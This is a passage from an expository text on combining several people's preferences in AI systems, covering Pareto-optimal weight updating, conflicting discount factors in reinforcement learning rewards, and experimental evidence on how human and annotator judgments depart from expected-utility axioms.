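In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) keep the full Pareto condition and work out what an AI system must do to satisfy it. In their example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. They have to choose the robot's policy before anyone sees the cake.

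An even split is worth 20 to each. Suppose the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice if the cake is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this policy, and so does Bob. Both prefer this policy, which is in effect a bet on the colour, to the even split.

Critch and Russell's Proposition 1 is that a robot can't match this if it looks at the cake and then maximises r times Alice's expected utility plus (1 − r) times Bob's, with r fixed.

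| Robot's choice | Weighted sum | Best when |
|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | 30r | r is above 2/3 |
| Even split | 20 | r is between 1/3 and 2/3 |
| All to Bob | 30(1 − r) | r is below 1/3 |

The colour doesn't appear in any of these sums, so the robot can treat a red cake and a green one differently only when two options tie. At r = 1/3, it could use the colour to choose between splitting the cake and giving it all to Bob, but Alice would still get at most 20. At r = 2/3, the tie is between splitting the cake and giving it all to Alice, so Bob would get at most 20. With any fixed weights, at least one of them expects no more than 20 instead of 27.

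### How the weights move

Critch and Russell find the policies that do work by combining the two people's views into one fictional decision problem. A hidden coin toss at the start puts the robot in "Alice's world" with probability w and in "Bob's world" with probability 1 − w. In each world, events follow that person's beliefs and only that person's utility counts. The robot's expected utility from a policy in this combined problem is w times the utility Alice expects from it plus (1 − w) times the utility Bob expects, each by their own beliefs.

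A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for both principals, each judging by their own beliefs. The mixture lemma implies that a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if it is the best policy in the combined problem for some w. As in the proof of Harsanyi's theorem, we can plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are the values Alice and Bob expect from it. Since the robot can also choose between policies at random, the points fill a polygon with no dents. The Pareto-optimal policies lie on its upper right edge, which consists of exactly the points that maximise some weighted sum of the two expectations.

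A robot in the combined problem would treat what it sees as evidence about which world it is in. By Bayes' rule, the probability of Alice's world is proportional to w times the probability that Alice gave to the robot's observations. This yields the recursion that is Critch and Russell's main result. At every step, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities, in which

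weight of principal j ∝ starting weight of j × probability that j gave to everything observed so far, given the actions taken

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the weights change as follows.

| | Starting weight | Probability given to red | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Bob | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

With the new weights, giving Alice the whole cake scores 27, an even split scores 20 and giving it all to Bob scores 3, so Alice gets the whole cake. If the cake is green, the weights reverse and Bob gets the whole cake. Any starting weight for Alice between about 0.18 and 0.82 leads to the same policy.

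Principals with the same beliefs give every observation the same probability, so their weights never change and the result is Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum. If their beliefs differ, the weights are the ones in Mongin's proof, where Ana's gains counted for more on the day she thought more likely. The impossibility doesn't apply to the robot because it has no single utility function over outcomes. Its preference about who gets the cake depends on the colour, which matters to neither Alice nor Bob.

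This robot gives more weight to both the forecasts and the wishes of whoever predicts better. Favouring the better forecasts makes sense, but Critch (2017) admits in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that favouring the same person's wishes is a little counterintuitive. The effect can become extreme over time. Suppose the robot makes one yes-or-no observation a day, and Alice expects "yes" 60 per cent of the time while Bob expects it 50 per cent of the time. If Alice is right and they start with equal weights, 60 yeses in the first 100 days bring the weights to 0.88 for Alice and 0.12 for Bob. After 300 yeses in 500 days, Bob's weight is about 0.00004, so the robot practically ignores him even though his forecast was only 10 percentage points off.

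*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) tested the rule on a simulated frozen lake, a small grid with two goals. One principal wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed every move would succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed each move had a 20 per cent chance of slipping to an unintended square.

When moves in fact always succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves. Each success multiplies the first principal's relative weight by 1/0.8, so eight successes multiply it by about six. When moves could slip, the agent's first move slipped. The first principal had given this a probability of zero, so that principal's weight fell to zero, and no later observation could have restored it.

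A principal who sees the bet going badly may end the cooperation, so the team also estimated how much reward the losing principal would expect at each position the agent reached, using 100 simulated runs from each. In the first case, the second principal's expected reward stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. The experiment shows when a principal would be tempted to end the cooperation, but the simulated principals had no way to do so.

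### Should an AI system settle such bets?

In a 2020 interview with Daniel Filan, Critch explained that he wants rival companies or countries to share control of powerful AI systems instead of racing to build their own. They are more likely to agree if the joint plan leaves no improvement unused, because each will compare it with going alone. But Critch doesn't present the result as a recommendation, and he thought the rule could treat people unfairly. A principal with mistaken beliefs may join gladly and then lose a little influence at every step for as long as the system runs. The harm he considered most likely, if the idea ever had a large effect, was that someone would simply apply the formula and leave such people badly off.

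Pareto optimality is also a weak requirement. As Critch notes, a policy that serves Alice and ignores Bob satisfies it. A reviewer of the 2018 NeurIPS paper doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, since they often prefer a fairer outcome to a Pareto-optimal one that favours someone else. The reviewer also doubted that people could, or would, state their beliefs precisely enough for the rule to work.

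People can still gain by misreporting their beliefs under this rule, a problem Critch rightly lists as unsolved. Another reviewer thought that the rule removes the incentive to cheat because it rewards accurate predictions, but the cake example shows that it doesn't. Suppose the starting weights are equal and Bob is honest, but Alice claims to think that red and green are equally likely. If the cake is red, her weight rises to 0.83 and she gets all of it. If it is green, her weight falls only to 0.36, which is above 1/3, so the robot splits the cake. By her real beliefs, she now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, instead of the 27 she would expect if she were honest. Bob expects 0.9 × 20 = 18, less than the 20 he would get from an even split.

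The theorem also assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still don't want to revise their own, an assumption Critch and Russell call critical. This is implausible in the cake example, since Alice would surely wonder why Bob is so confident that the cake is green. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved that people who start from the same prior probabilities can't disagree once their current beliefs are common knowledge. The disagreement in the theorem must therefore come from different priors. Critch told Filan that people do have different priors, but that they rarely know exactly what they disagree about, and that longer discussion usually uncovers a misunderstanding or a difference in information.

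*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) raises an objection that applies even if the principals' disagreement is stable. When the system is better informed than its principals, their bargain leaves the group worse off than necessary. In the cake example, the robot can see this without knowing the colour, because the bet produces a total utility of 30 whichever colour the cake is, while an even split produces 40. Alice and Bob expect a total of 54 only because at least one of them is badly wrong. Their agreement is spurious unanimity, like the trip to the coast. It also fails the 2014 test, since Alice gains from the bet only if the chance of red is above 2/3, and Bob only if it is below 1/3.

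Pitis suggests that a system could apply its own probabilities to everyone's utilities, which makes Harsanyi's theorem valid again. The system would then serve the preferences people would have if they shared its probabilities, and would sometimes refuse a policy that all of them want. This gives a lot of authority to a system whose probabilities may also be wrong, and rivals who distrust its forecasts may prefer to build their own system. Pitis also calls for efforts to bring people's probabilities closer together, and Critch hopes for mechanisms that help principals share what they know. Where evidence can settle the question, sharing it before the principals choose a policy is the better remedy. If Alice and Bob came to agree on any probability of red, at least one of them would expect 15 or less from the bet and would insist on half the cake.

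## Can one reward function carry several people's aims over time?

Alice and Bob's robot had one cake to divide, but a system that works for people over months or years takes many actions. Nobody can train it by listing every possible future and giving each a utility. Reinforcement learning instead gives the system a reward at each step and trains it to make the total large. Later rewards usually count for less. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it arrives one step from now and 8.1 if it arrives in two.

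The reward is normally Markovian, meaning it depends only on the current state and action, not on history. This keeps learning manageable but limits what a single reward function can express.

### From whole futures to a reward at each step

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that we can think of any goal or purpose as maximising the expected total of a single reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out which preferences make this true. The paper treats outcomes as histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. If a person's preferences over lotteries of histories satisfy the VNM axioms, each history h has a utility u(h). We can always turn these utilities into rewards by setting the reward for each step to the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. For example, a step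 that raises the utility from 5 to 8 has a reward of 3. But calculating this reward may require the whole history, so in general it is not Markovian.

Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom to get a Markovian reward. Under this axiom, putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), which depends on the step but not on the histories. We can state this condition using lotteries, without mentioning utilities. In the simplest case, γ(t) = 1. Suppose a robot has an even chance of a good day or a bad one, and has to spend an hour charging before one of the two. The axiom then requires indifference about which day the hour comes before.

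Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a utility function of the form

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where r is a Markovian reward. Because γ can vary from step to step, the formula covers plain totals, constant discounting and tasks that end and start again. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, came to a similar conclusion: a reward alone may not be enough, and the system may also need a multiplier at each step. A plain sum of rewards is enough only under a further axiom of additivity.

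Pitis reaches almost the same formula from dynamic consistency, the requirement that the system rank plans for tomorrow in the same way today as it will tomorrow. Let V be the value today of taking some action and then following a plan, and let V′ be the expected value tomorrow of following that plan. By dynamic consistency, V and V′ rank all plans alike, including random mixtures of plans. Two VNM utilities that do this can differ only by a positive affine transformation, so there are numbers R and γ, with γ positive, such that

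V = R + γV′

This is the Bellman form, on which most reinforcement learning algorithms rely. The reward is the constant in the transformation and the discount factor is the multiplier. Both can depend on the current state and action, but not on the plan.

### Tasks that no Markovian reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, showed that some simple tasks do not fit this form. Suppose a robot goes back and forth between two rooms, each with a left and a right button. Its designer wants it to press left in one room and right in the other, and doesn't mind which way round. The buttons don't affect where the robot goes, so the value of a policy is what it earns in the first room plus what it earns in the second. This gives

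V(left, right) + V(right, left) = V(left, left) + V(right, right)

If both acceptable policies have the highest possible value, then so do both unacceptable ones. The same problem arises when a robot on a grid may move in any direction but should always keep to the same one.

Abel and colleagues also gave efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward function for a task or establish that none exists. They ran one on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward function, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike.

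Bowling and colleagues trace the two-room problem to their fifth axiom. Which button is better in the second room depends on what the robot pressed in the first, and a Markovian reward can't reflect that choice unless the state includes it. If the state includes the whole history, the VNM axioms are enough without the fifth, so results like these concern what a system has to remember. Recording everything is impractical because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. A larger state also doesn't help with goals that violate the VNM axioms. For example, *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function cannot express a goal that leaves some outcomes incomparable.

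### Why different discount factors can't be combined

A system that serves several people faces this problem even if a Markovian reward represents each person's preferences perfectly. Pitis gives the example of an agent with two aims, which could just as well belong to two people. Each day it either plays or works. Play earns a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Under Harsanyi's theorem, a plan's value is the weighted sum of its values for the two aims, here with equal weights.

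| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Always play | 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.81 × 3 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it plays again. It does this every day and ends up following the worst plan in the table.

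The agent reverses its plan because the two aims have different discount factors, 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Today, playing tomorrow is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and working tomorrow is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent plans to work. When tomorrow comes, play is worth 0.5 and work 0.3, so it plays instead.

Pitis proves that no method of combining preferences avoids such problems while meeting five conditions:

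- VNM: the group's preferences satisfy the VNM axioms, as each person's do.
- Dynamic consistency: the group's plans for tomorrow are still its choice when tomorrow comes, and the same is true of each person.
- Pareto indifference: if everyone is indifferent between two plans, so is the group.
- Unrestricted domain: the method works for any preferences that people might have, including different discount factors.
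- Sensitivity: everyone's preferences can make a difference to the group's.

The proof calculates one quantity in two ways. Consider two plans that start with the same action today and differ only from tomorrow. Let D₁ be the difference between their values tomorrow for the first person, and D₂ the difference for the second. By the Bellman form, the differences today are γ₁D₁ and γ₂D₂, since the rewards for today's action cancel out. Harsanyi's theorem then gives the group's difference today as

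w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂

We could also apply the Bellman form to the group first, with its own discount factor γ, and then use Harsanyi's theorem for tomorrow's values. This gives

γ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂)

The two results must be equal. If the first person is indifferent between the plans and the second is not, then D₁ = 0 and the equation reduces to w₂γ₂D₂ = γw₂D₂, so γ = γ₂. If only the second person is indifferent, then γ = γ₁. The group's discount factor must therefore equal both people's, which is impossible if theirs differ. We can cancel the weights because sensitivity rules out weights of zero. The continuity axiom lets us build both kinds of plans by mixing others at random.

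This is close to Mongin's argument about beliefs, with days in place of weather and discount factors in place of probabilities. In his argument, the ratio in which Ana's gains counted against Ben's depended on whether it was sunny or rainy. Here, play counts against work in the ratio 1 to 1 today, 0.5 to 0.9 tomorrow and 0.25 to 0.81 the day after, and fixed weights can't reproduce all three ratios.

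If everyone has the same discount factor, the conflict disappears and a weighted sum of the rewards works. Pitis asks whether there is an "objective" time preference that a system should apply to everyone, but leaves the question open. Applying one would overrule people's own attitudes to waiting, which seem to me more like tastes than forecasts that could be wrong.

### Letting the weights change

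The proof uses the same weights today and tomorrow. Pitis avoids its conclusion by letting the weights depend on history. After each step, the system multiplies each person's weight by that person's discount factor. If the agent plays on the first day, the weights on the second are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Play is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and work 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, the same values they had when viewed from the first day, so the agent works on the second day and keeps working.

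The combined reward is no longer Markovian, but adding one number per objective to the state makes it Markovian again, so the system doesn't need to store its whole history. At each step, the system multiplies each number by γᵢ/γ, the person's discount factor divided by the group's. The theorem doesn't determine the group's γ. Pitis mentions using the highest individual discount factor, among other options, but stresses that the choice is normative.

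Like Critch and Russell's rule, which gave more weight over time to whoever predicted better, this one changes people's weights, but it favours whoever is more patient. After ten days, the weight on play is only 0.3 per cent of the weight on work.

### Collective discounting in economics

Economists had found the same conflict earlier. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) describe a household in which Constantine has a daily discount factor of 0.5 and Patience has one of 0.8. They choose between 10 units each now and 15 units each a day later by adding their utilities. The 10 units each are worth 20 in total and the 15 are worth 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they take the 10. If both options are delayed by another day, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they prefer to wait for the 15. Alone, Constantine would choose the 10 in both cases and Patience would choose the 15. Jackson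 and Yariv prove that whenever people's discount factors differ, any method of combining their utilities that respects unanimous preferences must be either dictatorial or inconsistent over time.

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, reply that this conflates three properties. Time consistency means that a plan chosen today is still the best one tomorrow. Time invariance means that the group ranks possible futures the same way on every date. Stationarity means that, on any single date, putting the same first day in front of two futures doesn't change their ranking. Any two of these imply the third. When people have different discount factors, the group's ranking can't be stationary unless there is a dictator, so the group has to give up one of the other two properties. Jackson and Yariv assume time invariance, so their group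 must be inconsistent. A group that gives up time invariance can be consistent, provided that each person's weight on date t is proportional to w × γᵗ, where w is that person's starting weight and γ their own discount factor. Pitis later derived the same rule for AI systems.

The distinction between stationarity and time consistency also affects the experimental evidence. Jackson and Yariv asked laboratory participants to choose payments for groups whose members had different discount factors. Three quarters of the participants showed a bias towards the present, and fewer than 2 per cent were consistent by Jackson and Yariv's definition. Millner and Heal object that the participants made only one-off choices, which test stationarity. Testing time consistency would require paying out the first instalment and then asking participants to choose again.

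Millner and Heal give an example in which moving weight towards the patient seems right, though it may look unfair. Ada and Bertha are twins who inherit equal shares of a fortune at 60. Ada is impatient and spends hers quickly, while Bertha saves. Ten years later, a planner who still weighted them equally and looked only at the future would give some of Bertha's savings to Ada. A time-consistent planner would leave Bertha's money alone. This planner's changing weights are equivalent to fixed weights on each twin's utility over the whole period since the inheritance, and Ada has already enjoyed more of hers.

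Other responses relax different conditions. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) observes that Jackson and Yariv assume constant weights and a fixed stream of consumption that everyone shares, which removes the main way to resolve the conflict. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) considers lotteries over when a reward arrives. There too, a group that respects unanimity and maximises expected discounted utility must copy one of its members. A group that gives up maximising expected discounted utility can keep stationarity and use everyone's discount rates. It can do this by finding the certain date that each person considers as good as the lottery and averaging those dates.

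### What historical discounting gives up

Time consistency is harder to defend when the people change. Millner and Heal contrast the twins with a country that discovers oil and decides in each generation how much to extract. They expect each generation to apply its own views afresh, but they offer this as a description, not an ideal. Pitis objects on normative grounds that dynamic consistency makes the first decision-maker a dictator over all later ones, who would have to carry out their ancestors' preferences.

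His compromise, historical discounting, lets the influence of old weights fade. At each step, the new weight is m times the weight that the consistent rule would give, plus (1 − m) times the person's current starting weight, where m (η in Pitis's notation) is between 0 and 1. At m = 1 the agent is fully consistent, and at m = 0 it uses only the current starting weights. In the original example, with a group discount factor of 0.9, the agent plays for one day and then works forever if m is above 0.9, but never starts work if m is 0.6 or less.

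Pitis also tested an agent whose tastes change. Over the first ten days, it gradually stops valuing ordinary play and starts valuing occasional play.

| m | What the agent does | Value to the first decision-maker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 days, then every 10 days | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 days, then every 10 days | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.105 |
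| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |

At m = 0.98, the first decision-maker loses almost nothing, because discounting makes the distant future nearly worthless to them. Later decision-makers eventually get what they want. The agent is not exactly dynamically consistent under this rule, since it will at some point abandon a plan that was best when it started. The resulting loss is small in this example, but it would be larger if the first decision-maker were very patient and cared about a project that takes decades. Someone also has to choose m, which determines how long people can bind their successors.

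### Which combinations of goals can one reward express?

Suppose now that everyone does have the same discount factor. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, ask which ways of combining several reward functions a single Markovian reward can reproduce, in the sense of ranking all policies in the same order. They prove that only weighted sums are possible. If a single reward reproduces the ranking at all, then so does one of the form

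R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₖRₖ

The reasoning is much the same as in Hänni's proof of Harsanyi's theorem, but it replaces the probabilities of outcomes with how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later occasions discounted.

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't cover this case directly. It applies to every lottery over a finite set of outcomes, whereas a policy can produce only some lotteries over a possibly infinite set of histories. Skalse and Abate note that his theorem can fail under those two changes, so their result needed its own proof.

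The theorem rules out several goals that a designer might want, except in special cases such as when one person always has the lowest total:

- Maximise the lowest of the individual totals.
- Maximise the first total, and use the second only to break ties.
- Reach a set threshold on as many totals as possible.
- Maximise one total, provided that another reaches a threshold.

Maximising the lowest expected total violated independence in Ana and Ben's case. Maximising one total subject to a threshold on another, a common goal in engineering, can also violate it, as Bowling and colleagues point out. Suppose a driverless taxi should make as many trips as possible while keeping its risk score at 2 or below. Policy A makes 5 trips with a risk of 1, and policy B makes 8 trips with a risk of 3, so A is better because B exceeds the risk limit. Now mix each policy equally with staying parked, which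 involves no trips and no risk. The mixture with B averages 4 trips with a risk of 1.5, which is within the limit, while the mixture with A averages only 2.5 trips. B's mixture is therefore better, which violates independence, and a larger state would not change that.

Skalse and Abate's result depends on requiring the reward to reproduce the whole ranking of policies. A Markovian reward can always make one particular policy come out best if that policy makes a fixed choice in each state. For example, the reward could be 1 for each action the policy would take and −1 for any other. But to write that reward, the designer would already have to know what the system should do in every state. Skalse and Abate argue that the full ranking matters because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly.

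They prove a similar limit for attitudes to risk. Suppose a person would rather have 5 for certain than an even chance of 11 or nothing. If the whole amount arrives in a single step, a designer can express this preference by making the reward rise more slowly as the amount grows. But when the amount builds up over many steps, the value of one more unit depends on how much has already arrived, which a Markovian reward doesn't record. A system meant to give priority to whoever has been worse off over their whole life faces the same limit, because it would have to keep a running total for each person.

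## How far do human judgments depart from the axioms?

Harsanyi's theorem and related theorems assume that each member's preferences satisfy the VNM axioms. Psychologists and economists have tested this assumption since the early 1950s, mostly by offering people choices between gambles. Researchers can run some of the same tests on the comparisons of chatbot answers that developers collect for training.

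### Independence

Allais proposed two choices, which are easiest to compare as lotteries with 100 numbered tickets. The prizes are in millions.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 2A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2B | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Many people choose 1A over 1B because it is certain, and 2B over 2A because it gives up very little probability for a much larger prize. If they maximise the expected value of some utility function u, the first choice implies

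u(1) > 0.10 × u(5) + 0.89 × u(1) + 0.01 × u(0)

Subtracting 0.89 × u(1) from both sides gives

0.11 × u(1) > 0.10 × u(5) + 0.01 × u(0)

The second choice implies

0.10 × u(5) + 0.90 × u(0) > 0.11 × u(1) + 0.89 × u(0)

Subtracting 0.89 × u(0) from both sides gives the reverse of the previous inequality, so no utility function fits both choices. Within each choice, the two options pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and under the independence axiom, what those tickets pay should not affect which option a person prefers.

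In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found this pattern with smaller sums, along with reversals like Dana's change of mind when a coin had to land heads first. Eighty per cent of their participants preferred 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. When they divided both chances by four, only 35 per cent chose the 3,000. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) repeated the 1979 questions with 4,098 people in 19 countries, and 94 per cent of the results replicated, though some effects were weaker.

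Allais's own pattern depends more on the experiment's design. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko pooled 81 experiments in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*. The pattern usually appeared when the sums were large and hypothetical, but some other designs reversed it.

Random error also explains part of the effect. Suppose everyone prefers the certain 3,000 but makes mistakes as the Bradley–Terry model describes, so that 80 per cent choose it. Dividing both chances by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so the model predicts that 59 per cent will then choose the 3,000. Such errors can pull the figure towards 50 per cent but not down to 35. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the problem by asking 900 people to value such gambles instead of choosing between them. They found no systematic preference of Dana's kind, so the 1979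 percentages probably overstate how many people have that preference.

Larger datasets still favour other theories over expected utility. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected choices on almost 10,000 pairs of gambles and used neural networks to search for the theory that best predicted those choices. In the most accurate theories, the weight a person gives to a prize or a probability depends on what else is on offer.

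### Unknown probabilities

Savage's axioms imply that people act as if they assigned a probability to every event. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices that contradict this. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather win a prize if the ball is red than if it is black, which implies P(red) > P(black). But they would also rather win on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", again choosing the bet with known odds. This implies P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), and so P(black) > P(red).

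Ambiguity aversion, the tendency to avoid unknown odds, is common but not universal. *Ambiguity Aversion Is Not Universal* (Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann, 2018) reports experiments with more than 500 people. Participants avoided unknown odds when they had a moderate chance of a gain. When the gain was unlikely or they stood to lose money, they were indifferent or preferred the unknown odds.

### Transitivity

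In 1969 Tversky set out to produce cycles in people's choices. He used five gambles, from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00, in which each step added 1/24 to the chance and took 25 cents off the prize. He showed the chances as shaded parts of a wheel, so that neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely. People who picked the larger prize between neighbours, but the better chance between the first and last gambles, chose in a cycle. Tversky screened 18 students, kept the eight who seemed most prone to this, and gave them each pair 20 times. Most of them usually chose in cycles.

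Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) argued in *Transitivity of Preferences* that such majorities don't prove that anyone has cyclic preferences. Suppose a person's ranking varies, and is x, y, z a third of the time, y, z, x another third and z, x, y the rest. They then choose x over y, y over z, and z over x two thirds of the time each, although their ranking is transitive at every moment. Varying transitive rankings do have to satisfy a weaker condition:

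P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

The example just meets the limit of 1, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. If each probability in the circle were 0.75, the sum would be 0.75 + 0.75 − 0.25 = 1.25, and no mixture of transitive rankings could produce the choices. Regenwetter and colleagues re-examined data from Tversky and more than 20 other studies, and found most people's choices consistent with preferences that vary but are always transitive.

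The psychologist Michael Birnbaum objected that their test assumes repeated answers are independent, which is false if someone changes their mind partway through. His own method compares whole patterns of answers across repetitions and also finds few people with stable cycles. A person whose ranking varies could not be money-pumped as reliably as Carl, but a single utility function doesn't describe them either.

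### Context effects

The Bradley–Terry model extends to larger menus through a rule that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Under this rule, the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available. Suppose half of commuters drive and half take a red bus. If the city adds an identical blue bus, Luce's rule predicts that a third will choose each. But half would presumably still drive, and the two buses would share the rest.

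The attraction effect is a more serious problem, because adding an option can increase another option's share. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) found that people chose a product more often when the menu also included one clearly inferior to it but not to its main rival. No model in which each option has its own utility allows this, even if the utilities are random. But Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) found the effect mainly when products appeared as lists of numbers, and seldom when people saw pictures or tried the products.

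Comparisons of only two options can also show context effects. If one score per option is enough to predict choices, the scores that explain how often A and B each beat C also determine how often A beats B. Near-copies should violate this, because people compare them on the few details that differ and so pick the better one more reliably than the scores imply. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7 per cent of the votes that picked a winner, while the two models' results against shared opponents implied 60.3 per cent.

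They measured the effect with a multiplier k on the score difference:

log-odds of i beating j = k × (sᵢ − sⱼ)

With k set to 1 for unrelated models, it is 1.12 for models from the same company, 1.26 for different sizes of one generation and 1.37 for versions of one model. At 1.37, a predicted 70 per cent becomes 76 per cent. The effect persisted across many checks, but its cause is less certain. Each voter may judge similar answers more sharply, or voters may differ over qualities that related models share. The test concerns a model's average score across prompts, whereas reward models score single answers, so Bakshi and colleagues treat the equivalent claim about reward models as a hypothesis.

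### Options left unranked

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti tested completeness by letting people leave pairs of gambles unranked and paying them based on the preferences they reported. About 40 per cent of participants left at least one pair unranked, though they didn't do so often. People contradicted themselves more when the experimenters forced them to choose.

People who compare chatbot answers often decline to pick one. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analysed Arena votes and found that, in one period, 18.7 per cent were ties and 17.0 per cent were "both are bad". A tie may mean indifference or a preferential gap. A "both are bad" vote also depends on a standard outside the pair, and the study attributes part of a rise in such votes to judges becoming more demanding.

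In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not, rather than compare them. Three people judged each prompt. At least two responses won majority approval on 85 of 107 prompts (79 per cent), which the researchers take as evidence that many prompts have several valid answers. But participants accepted 65 per cent of all responses, and if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 81 per cent of prompts would have met the same test. The result does show that people often find more than one answer good enough, though they may still be able to rank those answers.

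Some developers don't let annotators choose a tie. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), NVIDIA's annotators had to prefer one response unless neither was valid, because the team wanted them to look harder at small differences. Forcing a choice makes the data look complete whether or not the annotators' preferences are.

### Disagreement in training data

The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. Agreement rates like this depend heavily on how a study counts ties. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared research ideas and could call a tie. Two people gave the same answer 44 per cent of the time, but they picked opposite winners in only 10 per cent of cases.

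*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines two datasets that keep each annotator's answer. MultiPref has four annotators per pair of responses, and HelpSteer2 has three to five. Annotators disagreed about the better response on 39 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving aside cases with only ties or slight preferences. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

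The researchers then read samples of these pairs to find out why people had disagreed. A pair could have several causes, and these were the most common:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Two styles of refusal | 20% | 0% |
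| Refusing on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |

Most of these disagreements are about how to answer, and a user could settle many of them by saying how long the answer should be or what the request meant. Few are about moral or political values.

Published datasets can hide such disagreement. Wang and colleagues' raw preferences had a kappa of 0.49. They kept the three most similar answers for each pair and discarded pairs on which even those differed widely, which raised kappa to 0.84. Removing pairs whose average answer was close to zero raised it to 0.88. The filtering may give a reward model cleaner data, but the final kappa is a poor measure of how much people agree.

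Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) built *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* to see how preferences differ between populations. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Many of the conversations were about values or controversial subjects. At the start of every conversation, participants rated each of up to four responses on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

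The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, one model ranked four places lower among participants in the United States, another seven places lower in Asia, and a third seven places higher in Africa. The ranking also depended on the subject, with one model doing well on controversial topics and poorly in ordinary conversations. Even the model that Americans chose most often would be the favourite only 45 per cent of the time when shown with three others, compared with 25 per cent by chance.

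Some of these differences come from small samples. When Kirk and colleagues drew random groups of 100 people, the rankings varied considerably from sampling alone. People in different regions also asked about different things, but differences remained when people asked the same question. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists, and they preferred different responses.

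The choice of raters also affected who was satisfied. When 100 white Americans picked the model, average ratings across the whole population were slightly better than when a representative sample of 100 people picked it, but non-white participants were worse off.

### Error, disagreement or inconsistency?

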